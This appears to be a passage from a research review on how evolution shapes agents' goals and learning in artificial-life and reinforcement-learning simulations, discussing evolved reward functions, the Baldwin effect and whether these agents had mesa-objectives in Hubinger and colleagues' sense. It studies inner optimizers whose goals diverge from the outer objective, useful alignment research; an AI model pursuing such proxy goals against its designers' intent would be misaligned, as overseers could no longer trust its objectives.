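| Population | Average survival in steps | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
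|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Once again, the two kinds of population that learned ranked highest, in the same order. The gap between the two was only 61 steps, or 6%. That is too large to be chance, since the standard errors were under 8 steps, but it is small for an experiment famous for combining evolution with learning.

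Inherited goals may account for only part of that gap. Agents in the populations with both also inherited a better or worse starting behaviour, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of inherited goals. Separating them would require agents that inherit the evaluation network but start life with random action weights.

It is also surprising that the learning-only populations outlasted those with fixed weights by 109 steps. The learning-only agents inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped their evaluators. One possible reason is that a population lasts as long as its last survivor, and a few agents probably had useful evaluators by luck.

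Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because the runs were short. An agent that started with full energy could walk 333 steps without eating, so a 2,000-step run covers only about six lives of that length. The rebuilt experiment is therefore better evidence that learning helps than it is of how evolution affects goals over many generations.

### When behaviour became inborn

Ackley and Littman looked at the genes in the original runs that affected how agents dealt with food. Mitchell and Forrest report that early in a run, the genes that made being near food rewarding varied little across the population, while the genes for the starting weights of the action network varied more. Later in the run, this pattern reversed.

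If a gene hardly varies across a population, most mutations to it are probably harmful. If each gene had a 5% chance of mutating at every birth, only about 8% of lineages would still carry the original version after 50 generations without selection (0.95⁵⁰). If nearly everyone still has it, either selection must have been removing the mutants or the whole population must descend from a recent ancestor. But recent shared ancestry would tend to make both sets of genes uniform, so it doesn't easily explain why one set varied more than the other, or why that difference reversed.

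In Ackley and Littman's explanation, early agents had to learn to approach food. An agent that inherited a bad evaluation of food learned the wrong behavior, so selection kept the evaluation intact. Meanwhile, mutations eventually produced action weights that made newborn agents approach food without learning. Once agents had these weights, a mutation in the evaluation of food did much less harm, and the genes for it began to drift, changing randomly without selection.

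The replacement of learned behaviour by inborn behaviour is a form of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated it in a much simpler model in 1987. Their networks had 20 connections, each of which could be on or off, and only one of the roughly one million combinations worked. A gene could fix a connection as on or off, or leave it open. Each network then had 1,000 guesses at its open connections, and scored higher the sooner it found the right combination.

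A network with ten connections fixed correctly and ten open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right on each guess, so it has about a 62% chance of succeeding in a lifetime of 1,000 guesses. If it couldn't guess, its ten correct genes would give it no advantage. With guessing, each further correct gene halves the expected number of guesses, so selection can accumulate correct genes one at a time. In Hinton and Nowlan's experiments, evolution found networks with every connection fixed correctly only when the networks could learn this way.

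Inborn behaviour replaces learned behaviour only if learning has drawbacks. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* argues that researchers have concentrated on the benefits of learning and neglected its drawbacks. In Ackley and Littman's simulated world, an agent that had to learn about food could starve before it did. Where learning has few drawbacks, there is little selection pressure for the behaviour to become inborn, and the inherited evaluation that guides learning should last longer.

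More strangely, the agents had become good at evading carnivores from birth, although their evaluation networks would have taught them the wrong lessons about carnivores. Since the agents already ran away, they didn't have to learn to. Ackley and Littman, as quoted by Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, wrote that the action network "apparently shielded the maladapted learning network from the fitness function". By "fitness function" they meant selection by survival and reproduction, since there was no written score.

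The agents' behaviour was well suited to their world but their internal evaluator was not, so someone watching them would naturally but wrongly conclude that they had inherited a dislike of carnivores. Their ill-suited evaluation of carnivores survived because it did little harm, whereas selection favoured the food reward in the forager with twelve days to live because it helped.

The agents' continued learning should limit how bad a shielded evaluator can get. If carnivores had a weight of +1, every successful escape would lower the evaluation and make the next escape less likely. Enough escapes could undo the inborn skill, and selection would then act against the evaluator again. Evaluators are more likely to persist if they give carnivores no weight, or if their wrong weights change behavior too slowly to matter in one life.

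It is uncertain how strong these effects were. Mitchell and Forrest wrote that the shift from learned to inborn behaviour had not been fully analysed, and that nobody had determined how strong it was.

### Goals in a changing world

Damoulas and colleagues argue that genes should not specify actions in too much detail when the world changes, because an action that helps one generation may kill the next. A rule for judging results can stay useful longer, since gaining energy remains good even if the way to get it changes.

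They tested this with agents that had one or two internal drives, such as an energy level, each with ten possible states. Every action raised a drive, lowered it or left it unchanged. In some agents, the genome contained a reward for each change of internal state, and the agent used a standard learning rule to learn which actions earned the most reward. In others, the genome set the value of each action directly, and the agent did not learn. Unlike Ackley and Littman, the researchers wrote a fitness function, which scored agents on how well they filled their drives and kept them full.

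In a stable world with one drive, agents that learned from inherited rewards and agents that inherited action values but couldn't learn both evolved perfect scores, though the learners took fewer generations. The researchers then reversed the effect of every action in each generation, so that an action that had raised a drive now lowered it. The learners still achieved perfect scores, while the other agents did badly. Even when the reversal came only once every 600 generations, the scores of the agents that couldn't learn dropped suddenly each time.

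The comparison favours learning, because each learner practised for at least 10,000 cycles before its test and was not penalised for mistakes during practice. In Ackley and Littman's world, agents could die while practising. But the result does support a condition on the decay of inherited goals: selection is likely to keep acting on an evaluator if each generation has to learn its behaviour afresh.

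### Distortions that helped

An evaluator can look wrong without having decayed. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) simulated agents with several architectures for acting and learning, in worlds of differing complexity. They used the term "motivation system" for whatever an animal uses to evaluate how its actions affect its fitness, and argued that this system has to evolve along with the behaviour it evaluates. Neither is much use at the start, because a learner with a poor evaluator learns the wrong things, and a good evaluator helps little if the agent can't act on it.

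Agents evolved motivation systems accurate enough for learning to improve the fitness of their behaviour in only some of the simulations. Evolution therefore did not always produce a working inner goal, even when the agents had everything they needed to use one. The motivation systems also tended to misrepresent the world in systematic ways, and these distortions often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive.

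A distortion can help an agent, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent often sees dark shapes in the distance, and one in ten is a predator. Running away uses 1 unit of energy, and failing to run from a predator loses the agent 50. An evaluator too simple to tell the shapes apart has to treat them all alike. Over ten encounters, it loses 50 units if it treats every shape as harmless and 10 if it treats every shape as a predator, even though the first judgment is right nine times in ten and the second only once. An evaluator that could tell the shapes apart would lose only 1, but until one evolves, selection favours the less accurate of the two simple ones.

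It would be hard to tell this useful error from shielded decay by reading an agent's weights alone. A researcher could test for the difference by giving newborn agents random action weights, which removes their inborn skills, and letting them learn from the evaluator. Agents with a usefully distorted evaluator should learn to survive better than agents with an accurate but equally simple one, while agents with a decayed evaluator should do worse.

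### Hunger without learning

Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, used motivations in a different way. Their agents, which they described in 2001, did not learn at all. They lived on a line of 900 cells and could rest, move, jump, eat or mate. Each could see only its own cell and the two beside it. Two internal signals depended on the agent's energy, *R*:

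*M*_E = max{(*R*₀ − *R*) / *R*₀, 0} and *M*_R = min{*R* / *R*₁, 1}

*M*_E is the motivation to find food, and *M*_R is the motivation to mate. The researchers set *R*₁, the energy level best suited to reproduction, to half of *R*₀, the "optimal" level. An agent with a tenth of the optimal energy therefore had a food motivation of 0.9 and a mating motivation of 0.2, while an agent with half the optimal energy had motivations of 0.5 and 1, respectively.

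The researchers gave the first agents instincts to eat or approach any grass they saw, try to mate with any neighbour and jump away if they had neighbours on both sides. The two motivations were connected to every possible action, but the connections all started at zero. Evolution could leave them at zero or change them so that the motivations affected behaviour in any way. In a second set of populations, the researchers suppressed the motivation signals.

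| Chance per step that grass appears in a cell | With motivations | Without motivations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived, with a larger final population | Survived |

Agents with and without motivations evolved behaviours that differed mainly in mating. Agents without motivations tried to mate whenever they had a neighbour. Each attempt used as much energy as twenty steps of rest, and a successful one also transferred energy equal to five portions of grass from the parents to the child. Agents with motivations evolved to mate mainly when their energy was high, and to concentrate on food when it was low. Both kinds evolved to rest when they could see nothing, although this was not one of the original instincts.

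A single connection could produce this. Suppose the presence of a neighbour adds 1 to the signal for mating, hunger subtracts 1.5 × *M*_E, and the competing signal for resting is 0. The agent mates only if *M*_E is below two-thirds, which means its energy is above a third of the optimal level.

Burtsev told a journalist that "we didn't force agents to follow these needs", according to the Foresight Institute. The starting weights were zero, which supports this claim. Another artificial life researcher objected that the agents might simply have had better information and used it more effectively. This objection is strong because both motivations are calculated from the agent's energy, and an agent without them had no other way to sense its energy. An agent that can sense its energy will usually manage it better than one that can't, whether or not we call the signal a motivation.

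These agents also lacked an evaluator like Ackley and Littman's. *M*_E compares energy with a stored target, as a thermostat does with temperature, but the researchers wrote that comparison. Evolution determined only what agents did when the signal was high. The experiment is good evidence that selection can produce agents that use an internal signal to switch between reflexes, but weak evidence that it can produce a new goal.

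### An installed learner with an evolved objective

The question of whether these experiments produced mesa-objectives therefore depends on who supplied which part.

| Experiment | The experimenters supplied | Evolution supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | The senses, the structure of both networks and the learning rule | The weights of the evaluation network and the starting weights of the action network |
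| Damoulas and colleagues | The drives, the learning rule and a written fitness function | The reward for each change in the drives |
| Batali and Grundy | The worlds and the architectures for acting and learning | The motivation systems and the behaviour |
| Burtsev and colleagues | The senses, both motivation formulas and the first instincts, but no learning rule | The effect of each motivation on each action |

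Ackley and Littman's agents can reasonably be said to have had a mesa-objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Each agent had an explicit evaluator in a separate network. The agent tried out moves, and its learning rule adjusted the action network to favour those that raised the evaluation. This is a crude search through possible weights. Burtsev and colleagues' agents cannot be said to have had a mesa-objective, because they did no internal search.

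The obvious objection is that Ackley and Littman installed the inner learner by hand. Evolution never had to discover learning, keep it or connect it to an evaluator, since every genome came with all of this in place. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how likely an outer process is to produce a mesa-optimizer. (Other researchers have evolved the learning rule itself, as Chalmers did for simple networks.)

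The choice of learner also mattered a great deal. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of if-then rules, which agents could adjust in much the same way. Populations that both evolved and learned with these rules survived for 1,277 steps on average, 202 more than with neural networks. That is over three times the difference inheritance made to the learning networks.

The reply to the objection is that Ackley and Littman gave the agents a place for an objective but did not choose the objective. They did not decide whether food, predators or company would count as good, and they wrote no score for evolution to copy into the agents. The experiment is therefore evidence about what an inner learner's objective may turn out to be if a learner exists, not about whether one will arise.

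A contrasting experiment shows that even successful learning can work against evolution, depending on the objective. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) built a system in which agents decided when to reproduce and learned from a reward that the researchers had based on energy. The agents lost interest in mating, which the researchers fixed by adding a reward for it. If the agents had inherited their rewards instead, those that lost interest in mating would have left few offspring, and selection would have acted against the rewards responsible.

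The reply is limited, however, because an evaluation network can only combine the inputs it receives. Ackley and Littman's agents sensed nearby objects and their own condition but had no count of their descendants, so every objective they could evolve was a stand-in for fitness. The design guaranteed this, so it is not a discovery that the agents didn't come to value fitness itself. Evolution determined which of the available stand-ins they used, and how strongly.

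In practice, the objective also favored immediate improvement over later gains. The learning signal at step *t* was the change in evaluation, *E*ₜ − *E*ₜ₋₁. Over a whole life these changes add up to the last evaluation minus the first, so an agent planning to maximize the total would aim for a high final evaluation. But the learning rule credited each move only with the immediate change. An agent that had to step away from a plant to get around a wall would learn to avoid that step, even though it led to food.

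A stricter test would reverse how newborn agents evaluate food and leave everything else alone. Early in a run, when agents still had to learn to approach food, those with the reversed evaluation should learn to avoid it. Later, when approaching food was inborn, the same change might have almost no effect for much of an agent's life. The evaluator would have the same structure in both cases, but only the early agents would depend on it to find food.

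## Rewards that evolved from birth and death alone

Ackley and Littman's agents inherited some behaviour as well as an evaluator, so agents with a bad evaluator could survive if their inborn behaviour was good. In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit a reward function but no behaviour. Every newborn starts with a random neural network and has to learn from its rewards how to find food, so selection can act on the reward function in every generation.

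### Energy, birth and death

The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled arena and eat by touching food with their front. Each item of food adds 1 unit of energy. Staying alive uses 0.001 units per step, and pushing uses extra energy in proportion to its force. One item lasts 1,000 steps at rest and about 300 at full power.

At every step, the program calculates each agent's chance of dying and of reproducing, without using a fitness function to rank the agents. The chance of dying is the sum of one part that falls as energy rises and another that rises with age. The age part is 0.0000002 × e^(0.000004*t*), where *t* is the agent's age in steps, so it is one in 5 million for a newborn and one in 92,000 after a million steps. The chance of reproducing rises with energy. A parent gives 40% of its energy to its child, which appears nearby, and the birth fails if the program finds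 no free space.

Kanagawa and Doya still had to choose these rules carefully. They tuned the chances of birth and death to keep the population around 130 to 150, and set energy use at levels where none of ten trial populations died out. When they doubled the energy used for movement, all ten died out.

An agent's reward at each step is

*r* = *w*_food × *n* + 0.01 × *w*_act × |*a*|,

where *n* is the number of items it has just eaten and |*a*| is the force of its movement. The two weights, *w*_food and *w*_act, are the agent's inherited goals. A child receives its parent's weights with small random changes, and they stay fixed for life. Every 1,024 steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that it earns more reward. The formula has no term for energy, survival or offspring, so, as in Ackley and Littman's experiment, any goal that evolved had to be a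 stand-in for fitness.

### The same food reward, different movement rewards

Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times from different random starting points. Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The researchers expected agents to evolve a liking for food and a dislike of effort.

The food weight became positive in all five runs, and most of the final values were above 4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The movement weight was slightly negative in three runs, as expected, which made movement mildly unpleasant. In the other two it was large and positive, which made movement strongly rewarding, even though the rules were the same in every run.

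Even an agent that gives food and movement the same weight can get most of its reward from moving. Suppose both weights are 5 and the agent always pushes with a force of 1, out of a maximum of about 113. Over 1,000 steps it earns 50 points for moving. The average agent ate about one item in that time, which would add only 5 points. Food still affects where such an agent goes, because it can earn the movement reward in any direction.

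Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a movement reward helps newborns, which have to explore before they have ever eaten, but may harm agents that already know how to forage. The agents' lifetimes make this plausible. The average agent lived for 6,310 steps, long enough for only six rounds of learning, but a generation took roughly 25,000 to 35,000 steps. The agents that became ancestors must therefore usually have lived much longer than average, so surviving the first few thousand steps was evidently a large part of leaving descendants.

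### What a random walk would have produced

Weights can also change by drift, so Kanagawa and Doya simulated mutation without selection in lineages that accumulated 100 or 1,000 random changes. The weights stayed near zero at first and then spread towards all four combinations of high and low values. The evolved weights, by contrast, all made food rewarding, and the researchers concluded that selection had acted on them.

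A rough calculation supports this for food. The mutations came from a Cauchy distribution in which half were smaller than 0.02 in size, but about one in 80 was larger than 1. With this distribution, a lineage's typical distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of mutations. After 350 generations without selection, half of all lineages would have moved by more than 350 × 0.02 = 7, ignoring the limits at −10 and 10. About a third would be above 4, a third below −4 and a third in between.

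A large weight by itself is therefore weaker evidence of selection than agreement between runs. Drift would make the food weight positive in all five runs one time in 32, and above 4 in all five about one time in 240. The number of agents in each run adds little evidence, because those alive at the end share recent ancestors.

The movement weights are less conclusive. The strongest evidence is that no run ended with a large negative weight, but drift would produce that result about one time in eight. The runs clearly differed in what their agents found rewarding, but this doesn't establish that selection favoured both versions, since it may have just tolerated a wide range of movement rewards.

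### Worlds where little evolved

Kanagawa and Doya then varied the size of the arena and the position of the food.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Items eaten per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Large and positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger arena | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than in the original |
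| Smaller arena | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear trend |
| Food near the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Food that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.96 | Similar to the original | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Little evolved in the two worlds where food was easy to find. For the smaller arena, Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection, because agents could eat enough whatever their rewards. Weak selection alone doesn't explain why the weights there stayed unusually steady, since it would have let them drift as they did in the random walk. Longer lives probably contributed. If the average agent lives for 120,668 steps, ten million steps fit fewer than a hundred successive lifetimes, so the weights had much less opportunity to change in either direction.

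The last world is better evidence that selection can act on the movement reward. Life there was about as hard as in the original world, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning matters more when food keeps moving, and that this favours rewards that save energy.

They also added a second type of food. When it was less nourishing than normal food, its reward weight ranged from negative to positive, although eating it always provided some energy. When it was poisonous and drained energy, its weight was positive in most runs. The weight for normal food was large and positive throughout. Selection apparently constrained the reward that mattered most but let the others vary, even when they had the wrong sign.

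### Adding predators

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that also inherit rewards and learn from scratch. Predators eat prey by touching them with their mouths and absorb 60% of their energy. Both species use the same formula, with two new terms:

*r* = *w*_food × *n* + 0.01 × *w*_act × |*a*| + 0.1 × *w*_prey × *s*_prey + 0.1 × *w*_predator × *s*_predator

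Here *s*_prey and *s*_predator measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 for none in view to 1 for contact. Prey with a negative *w*_predator find the sight of a predator unpleasant, which the researchers treat as a simple form of fear. With a predator weight of −10 and a food weight of 10, ten steps in contact with a visible predator would cancel the reward from one meal.

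In five runs of about ten million steps, many prey evolved the expected fear of predators, but even more evolved a positive weight for them. Prey also tended to evolve a strong attraction to other prey, with weights close to the maximum of 10.

Attraction to other prey seems to have mattered more than fear of predators. Prey that were attracted to other prey gathered in groups, were eaten less often, and had more offspring. In the family trees that Kanagawa and Doya reconstructed, prey with a negative weight for predators almost always had a positive weight for other prey. Many of them descended from prey with positive weights for both.

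The researchers also changed how well the predators hunted by varying the width of their mouths in one experiment and stopping their rewards from evolving in another. The predators whose rewards couldn't evolve kept weights close to zero, so they never learned to hunt well.

| Predators | Prey's weight for predators | Prey's weight for other prey | Average number of prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mouth (40°) | Mixed, with fear in the minority | Mostly negative | 308 |
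| Medium mouth (60°), the standard setting | Mixed | Mostly positive | 276 |
| Large mouth (80°) | Mostly negative | Mostly positive | 263 |
| Rewards not evolving | Mostly negative | Mostly negative | 319 |

Fear was more common when predators had large mouths. It was also common when predators were poor hunters, probably because prey that tried to avoid them usually succeeded. In the two safest worlds, prey evolved to dislike being near one another. In these simulations, a birth fails if crowding leaves no room for the child, and groups offer less benefit when predators pose little danger.

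### Whether liking predators is a mistake

A goal can differ from fitness without reducing it. There are reasons to think that the prey's enjoyment of seeing predators did little harm, even though it seems to be the wrong goal.

Prey with a positive predator weight tended to follow predators. Predators can see only what is in front of them, so the space behind one is fairly safe. Kanagawa and Doya also suggest that predators chasing prey lead their followers towards food. Prey had the most children when their predator weight was either around 6 or around −10, which suggests that prey can reproduce successfully by either following or avoiding predators.

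Prey with a stronger fear of predators, meaning more negative weights, were less likely to be killed by a predator in front of them but more likely to be killed by predators overall. The researchers attribute this to attacks from behind, which prey cannot see. The reward formula may add to the problem, because it penalizes seeing a predator rather than being near one, so prey can end the penalty by turning away.

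These are correlations, which is the main reason for caution. Prey with similar predator weights were often relatives and shared other traits, including their attraction to other prey, and those traits could explain why they had more children. Predators ate only 1% of prey in the standard world, so selection on fear may have been weak. The typical mutation was also about 16 times larger than in the 2024 study, which would let a weight under weak selection drift across its whole range. A direct test would reverse the predator weight in some newborns, leave their other weights alone and compare how many children they had.

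Until someone runs that test, the best reading is that liking predators was part of a successful strategy and may or may not have contributed to its success. The strategy would not work everywhere, since prey with higher positive weights had fewer children when the predators were poor hunters.

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. Touching one drained 50 units of energy, which was often fatal. The agents evolved to like the sight of pitfalls, and more than 80% of them died by running into one. Agents with a stronger liking for pitfalls still had more offspring, because uneaten food piled up around the edges of the dangerous areas while agents kept to the areas without pitfalls. The reward formula may have made the deaths hard to avoid. It gives the highest reward at the moment of contact, so evolution could not produce a liking for being near a pitfall without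 touching it.

### Rewards that mothers revise

Random mutation changes rewards slowly. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulates creatures called Ents, which eat plants, mate and collect objects in a three-dimensional world, and lets mothers adjust the rewards they pass on. A mother compares how much reward of each kind she has received with the expected amount for her age, which she inherited. Her child's reward for eating, for example, is slightly higher than hers if she has received more than expected from eating, and slightly lower if she has received less.

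Unlike the agents in the previous experiments, Ents started with rewards that Bailey chose by hand, including one for having offspring and 0.3 points for each coin they picked up. Coins were useless, and collecting them took time. Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins. With fixed rewards, every population spent too much time on coins and died out, even if it kept learning. With adjustable rewards, 10 of 12 populations survived a fast increase and 8 of 10 survived a slower one. The average coin reward in the survivors fell to 0.04 in the fast increase and 0.03 in the slower one.

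The adjustment rule tends to amplify whatever mothers happened to do, whether or not it was useful, because a mother who collects many coins makes coins more rewarding for her children. The coin reward fell because Ents that collected fewer coins had more children. When Bailey made coins boost energy and reproduction, the coin reward rose to its maximum of 1, while the food reward fell from 0.3 to as little as 0.04. When coins were strongly poisonous, all 12 populations died out before the coin reward could fall far enough.

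These goals belong to the population more than to the individual. All Ents share one neural network, which learns from the rewards of every living Ent. A child with a low coin reward therefore behaves much like its neighbours, but its experience makes the shared network slightly less likely to seek coins. Bailey compares the process to a majority vote.

The surviving populations evolved similar rewards for coins, but their rewards for food varied more. When body traits such as size and lifespan could evolve too, the final food reward ranged from 0.20 to 0.62 among the populations that survived the slower increase. Under the faster increase, all 12 populations with evolving bodies died out.

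### Rewards selected for the group

What evolves also depends on whose success counts. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019), Wang, Hughes and colleagues used two games in which five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick them too quickly.

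Each player's reward was its own score plus the output of a small evolved network, which took every player's recent performance as input. A player could therefore find other players' success rewarding or unpleasant. The program copied successful networks according to a written score, without births or deaths.

The reward networks evolved to be selfish when each player had its own, and the program matched players at random and selected networks by individual scores. The groups scored about zero in Cleanup, no better than players without reward networks. Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total score. They still used individual scores to select the networks that controlled behaviour. The players now cooperated in both games, and did about as well as players with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

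The evolved rewards also differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for players to enjoy others' success. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, which the researchers interpret as a more complicated preference that kept players from taking too many apples. The games' different requirements are an obvious cause of these differences, whereas Kanagawa and Doya's movement rewards differed between runs of the same world.

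### Rewards that compete to be mastered

Selection can also work without any outside measure of success, even survival. In *Habitats*, a Google DeepMind system from November 2026, language models write the rewards, and a reward is kept only if the agent trained on it scores higher on it than any other agent. The table gives invented scores for three rewards that a simulated runner might have.

| Agent trained to | Score for running forwards | Score for jumping | Score for moving fast in any direction |
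|---|---|---|---|
| Run forwards | 90 | 10 | 85 |
| Jump | 5 | 60 | 10 |
| Move fast in any direction | 80 | 15 | 70 |

The first two rewards survive. The third disappears because the agent trained to run forwards scores 85 on it, while the agent trained on it scores only 70. Bolouri and colleagues saw something similar when they ran the system in a card-handling world. One agent, trained on a reward about arithmetic patterns, did so well on other rewards that it eliminated several specialists. The language models then proposed new kinds of reward, and the variety recovered.

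In a world with a simulated cheetah, different rewards produced crawling, repeated jumping and a steady backward gallop. By the researchers' measure, the final agents were 1.8 times as diverse in their behavior as those from a version without the language model that plans new rewards. The comparison is rough because the measure depends on the rewards each version generated.

These goals are unspecified only in the sense that no person specified them. For example, the planning model wrote the instruction for a cheetah to run backwards, which it called a "High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop". The variety of goals therefore comes largely from what language models propose, and selection removes the proposals that agents can't master. Bolouri and colleagues warn that automating the choice of objectives could produce unintended goals outside controlled simulations.

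### Telling evolved goals apart

In most of these experiments, researchers can read an agent's goals directly from its weights or code. This would be much harder from behaviour alone. Bailey notes that methods for inferring rewards from behaviour can produce several plausible answers for the same observations.

Agents with different reward weights can have the same best behaviour. For example, a food weight of 4 and a movement weight of −0.4 favour the same behaviour as weights of 8 and −0.8, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of options unchanged. But rescaling cannot turn a dislike of movement into a liking for it, so Kanagawa and Doya's runs did produce different goals.

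Different goals can also lead to similar scores as long as conditions stay the same. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used two automated searches to find extra rewards that would help agents solve small puzzles with keys and doors. Both searches selected rewards using an explicit score for how well agents learned two training puzzles. One search chose a reward with positive weights for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. The other search's reward slightly penalized dropping things. In 20 new runs per puzzle, agents with the first reward did not do significantly better than agents with the second on either training puzzle, but they did clearly better on a third puzzle that neither search had used.

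The first reward works like a set of needs that agents earn points for reducing. Metoyer also retrained agents on one of the original puzzles after adding an action that set every need to zero. Their average success over training fell from 0.83 to 0.14, which was worse than with no extra reward. The searches did not select against this weakness because the action did not exist when they were run.

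A similar test could separate Kanagawa and Doya's two kinds of forager. Both kinds have reason to move around and steer towards food while it is available. If a researcher removed all the food, kept the agents alive and let them go on learning, those whose rewards penalize effort should gradually stop moving, while those whose rewards favour it should keep pushing at full power.

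## Whether evolution produces learning and planning by itself

Kanagawa and Doya, like Ackley and Littman, let evolution set what their agents found rewarding but built in the learning algorithm by hand. Leite, Candadai and Izquierdo also built in the learning algorithm in *Reinforcement learning beyond the Bellman equation*. They evolved networks that judge actions but used a standard method to train the networks that act. To find out whether evolution produces learning or planning by itself, experimenters have to let that ability evolve.

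### When an inner optimizer is worth having

Evolution can tune an agent's responses in advance or produce an agent that works them out as it goes. Hubinger and colleagues expect the second option to work better when tasks vary a great deal. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, but a chess player constantly meets new positions, too many for any list of responses to cover.

A toy model in their paper makes the trade-off explicit. The outer process has *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the range of candidate behaviours. It spends *f*(*x*) bits on producing an agent that can do *x* bits of searching for itself on every task. It divides the rest among *N* kinds of task, each of which needs its own behaviour. The total that goes into each task is then

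(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Without inner search the total is *P* / *N*, so inner search is better whenever *N* is greater than *f*(*x*) / *x*. The table uses invented figures, with *P* set to 1,000 and 600 bits needed to produce an agent that does 20 bits of search.

| Kinds of task | Total per task without inner search | Total per task with inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 420 |
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
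| 30 | 33 | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 |

Pressure towards short programs can also lead to planning, even when the task never varies. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, while a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. An outer process that strongly favours short programs might therefore produce a maze solver even if it used only one maze. A penalty on running time favours the list instead, because searching takes time.

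An inner optimizer must also be reachable through small improvements, because that is how both evolution and gradient descent work. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce error. If a partial optimizer is useless, neither process may ever produce a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues think that networks with some memory have an advantage here, because they can store intermediate results and keep working on them. All of this was theory in 2019, and they expected inner optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

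### Learning rules that selection found

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, had already tested the effect of variety. Small networks had to learn to sort patterns of ones and zeros into two classes. Their connection strengths started at random, so the genome could not store the answers. It held only a formula for changing each connection after each example:

Δ*w* = *k*₀(*k*₁*w* + *k*₂*a* + *k*₃*o* + *k*₄*t* + *k*₅*wa* + *k*₆*wo* + *k*₇*wt* + *k*₈*ao* + *k*₉*at* + *k*₁₀*ot*)

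Here *w* is the current strength of the connection, *a* is the input it carries, *o* is the network's output and *t* is the correct answer. A string of 35 bits set the eleven *k* values. The program scored each formula by training new networks with it on 20 tasks, going through the examples ten times, and then measuring their errors. A formula that produced no learning would score about 50%.

Forty random formulas scored between 40% and 60% at the start. After 1,000 generations, the best formulas from ten runs averaged 92.3%. Two of the runs had found the delta rule, which engineers already used:

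Δ*w* = *η* × *a* × (*t* − *o*)

This rule strengthens the connections from active inputs when the output is too low and weakens them when the output is too high. The number *η* sets the size of the change. One version scored 98.0%, and the other, with a smaller *η*, scored 89.6%. Two more runs found close variants that scored 98.3% and 97.6%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. About one in 1.5 million of the possible genomes encodes some version of the delta rule, and a run tries at most 40,000 genomes, so random sampling would find the rule in about 3% of runs. Chalmers reports finding it in perhaps 20%. However, Chalmers acknowledges choosing the terms of the formula knowing that they allowed the delta rule. The networks also received the correct answer after every example, unlike an animal looking for food.

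Chalmers then tested the evolved formulas on ten tasks that had played no part in their evolution.

| Number of tasks during evolution | Average score on those tasks | Average score on ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

With a single task, evolution produced a formula that was almost useless for anything else. Chalmers compares this to the development of an innate ability. With about ten tasks, scores on new tasks were already close to scores on the tasks used during evolution. This supports the prediction that a variety of tasks favours general learners, at least when the genome can express them.

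### Bees that learned from nectar

Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, tested a harder case, in which agents found out how good their choice was but not which choice was right. Simulated bees landed 100 times in a field of blue and yellow flowers. Flowers of one colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour held 1 microlitre, and the rest were empty. The better colour varied between generations, and the two colours swapped nectar contents partway through each bee's life. Fitness was the average amount of nectar collected.

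Each bee had 28 genes, which determined the connections in its small network, their starting strengths, and when and how they changed. In five of ten runs, the bees evolved to prefer the better colour and to switch soon after the swap. In the other five, they evolved to avoid bare ground but never to learn from nectar. Learning was hard for evolution to reach because it required eight genes to take suitable values almost simultaneously, and bees with suitable values for all but one or two of these genes still failed to learn.

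At its simplest, the successful rule kept an estimate *V* of the nectar in each colour and changed it after a landing by

Δ*V* = *η* × (*R* − *V*),

where *R* is the nectar just received. The evolved value of *η* was about 0.8, so the latest flower counted for far more than all the earlier ones.

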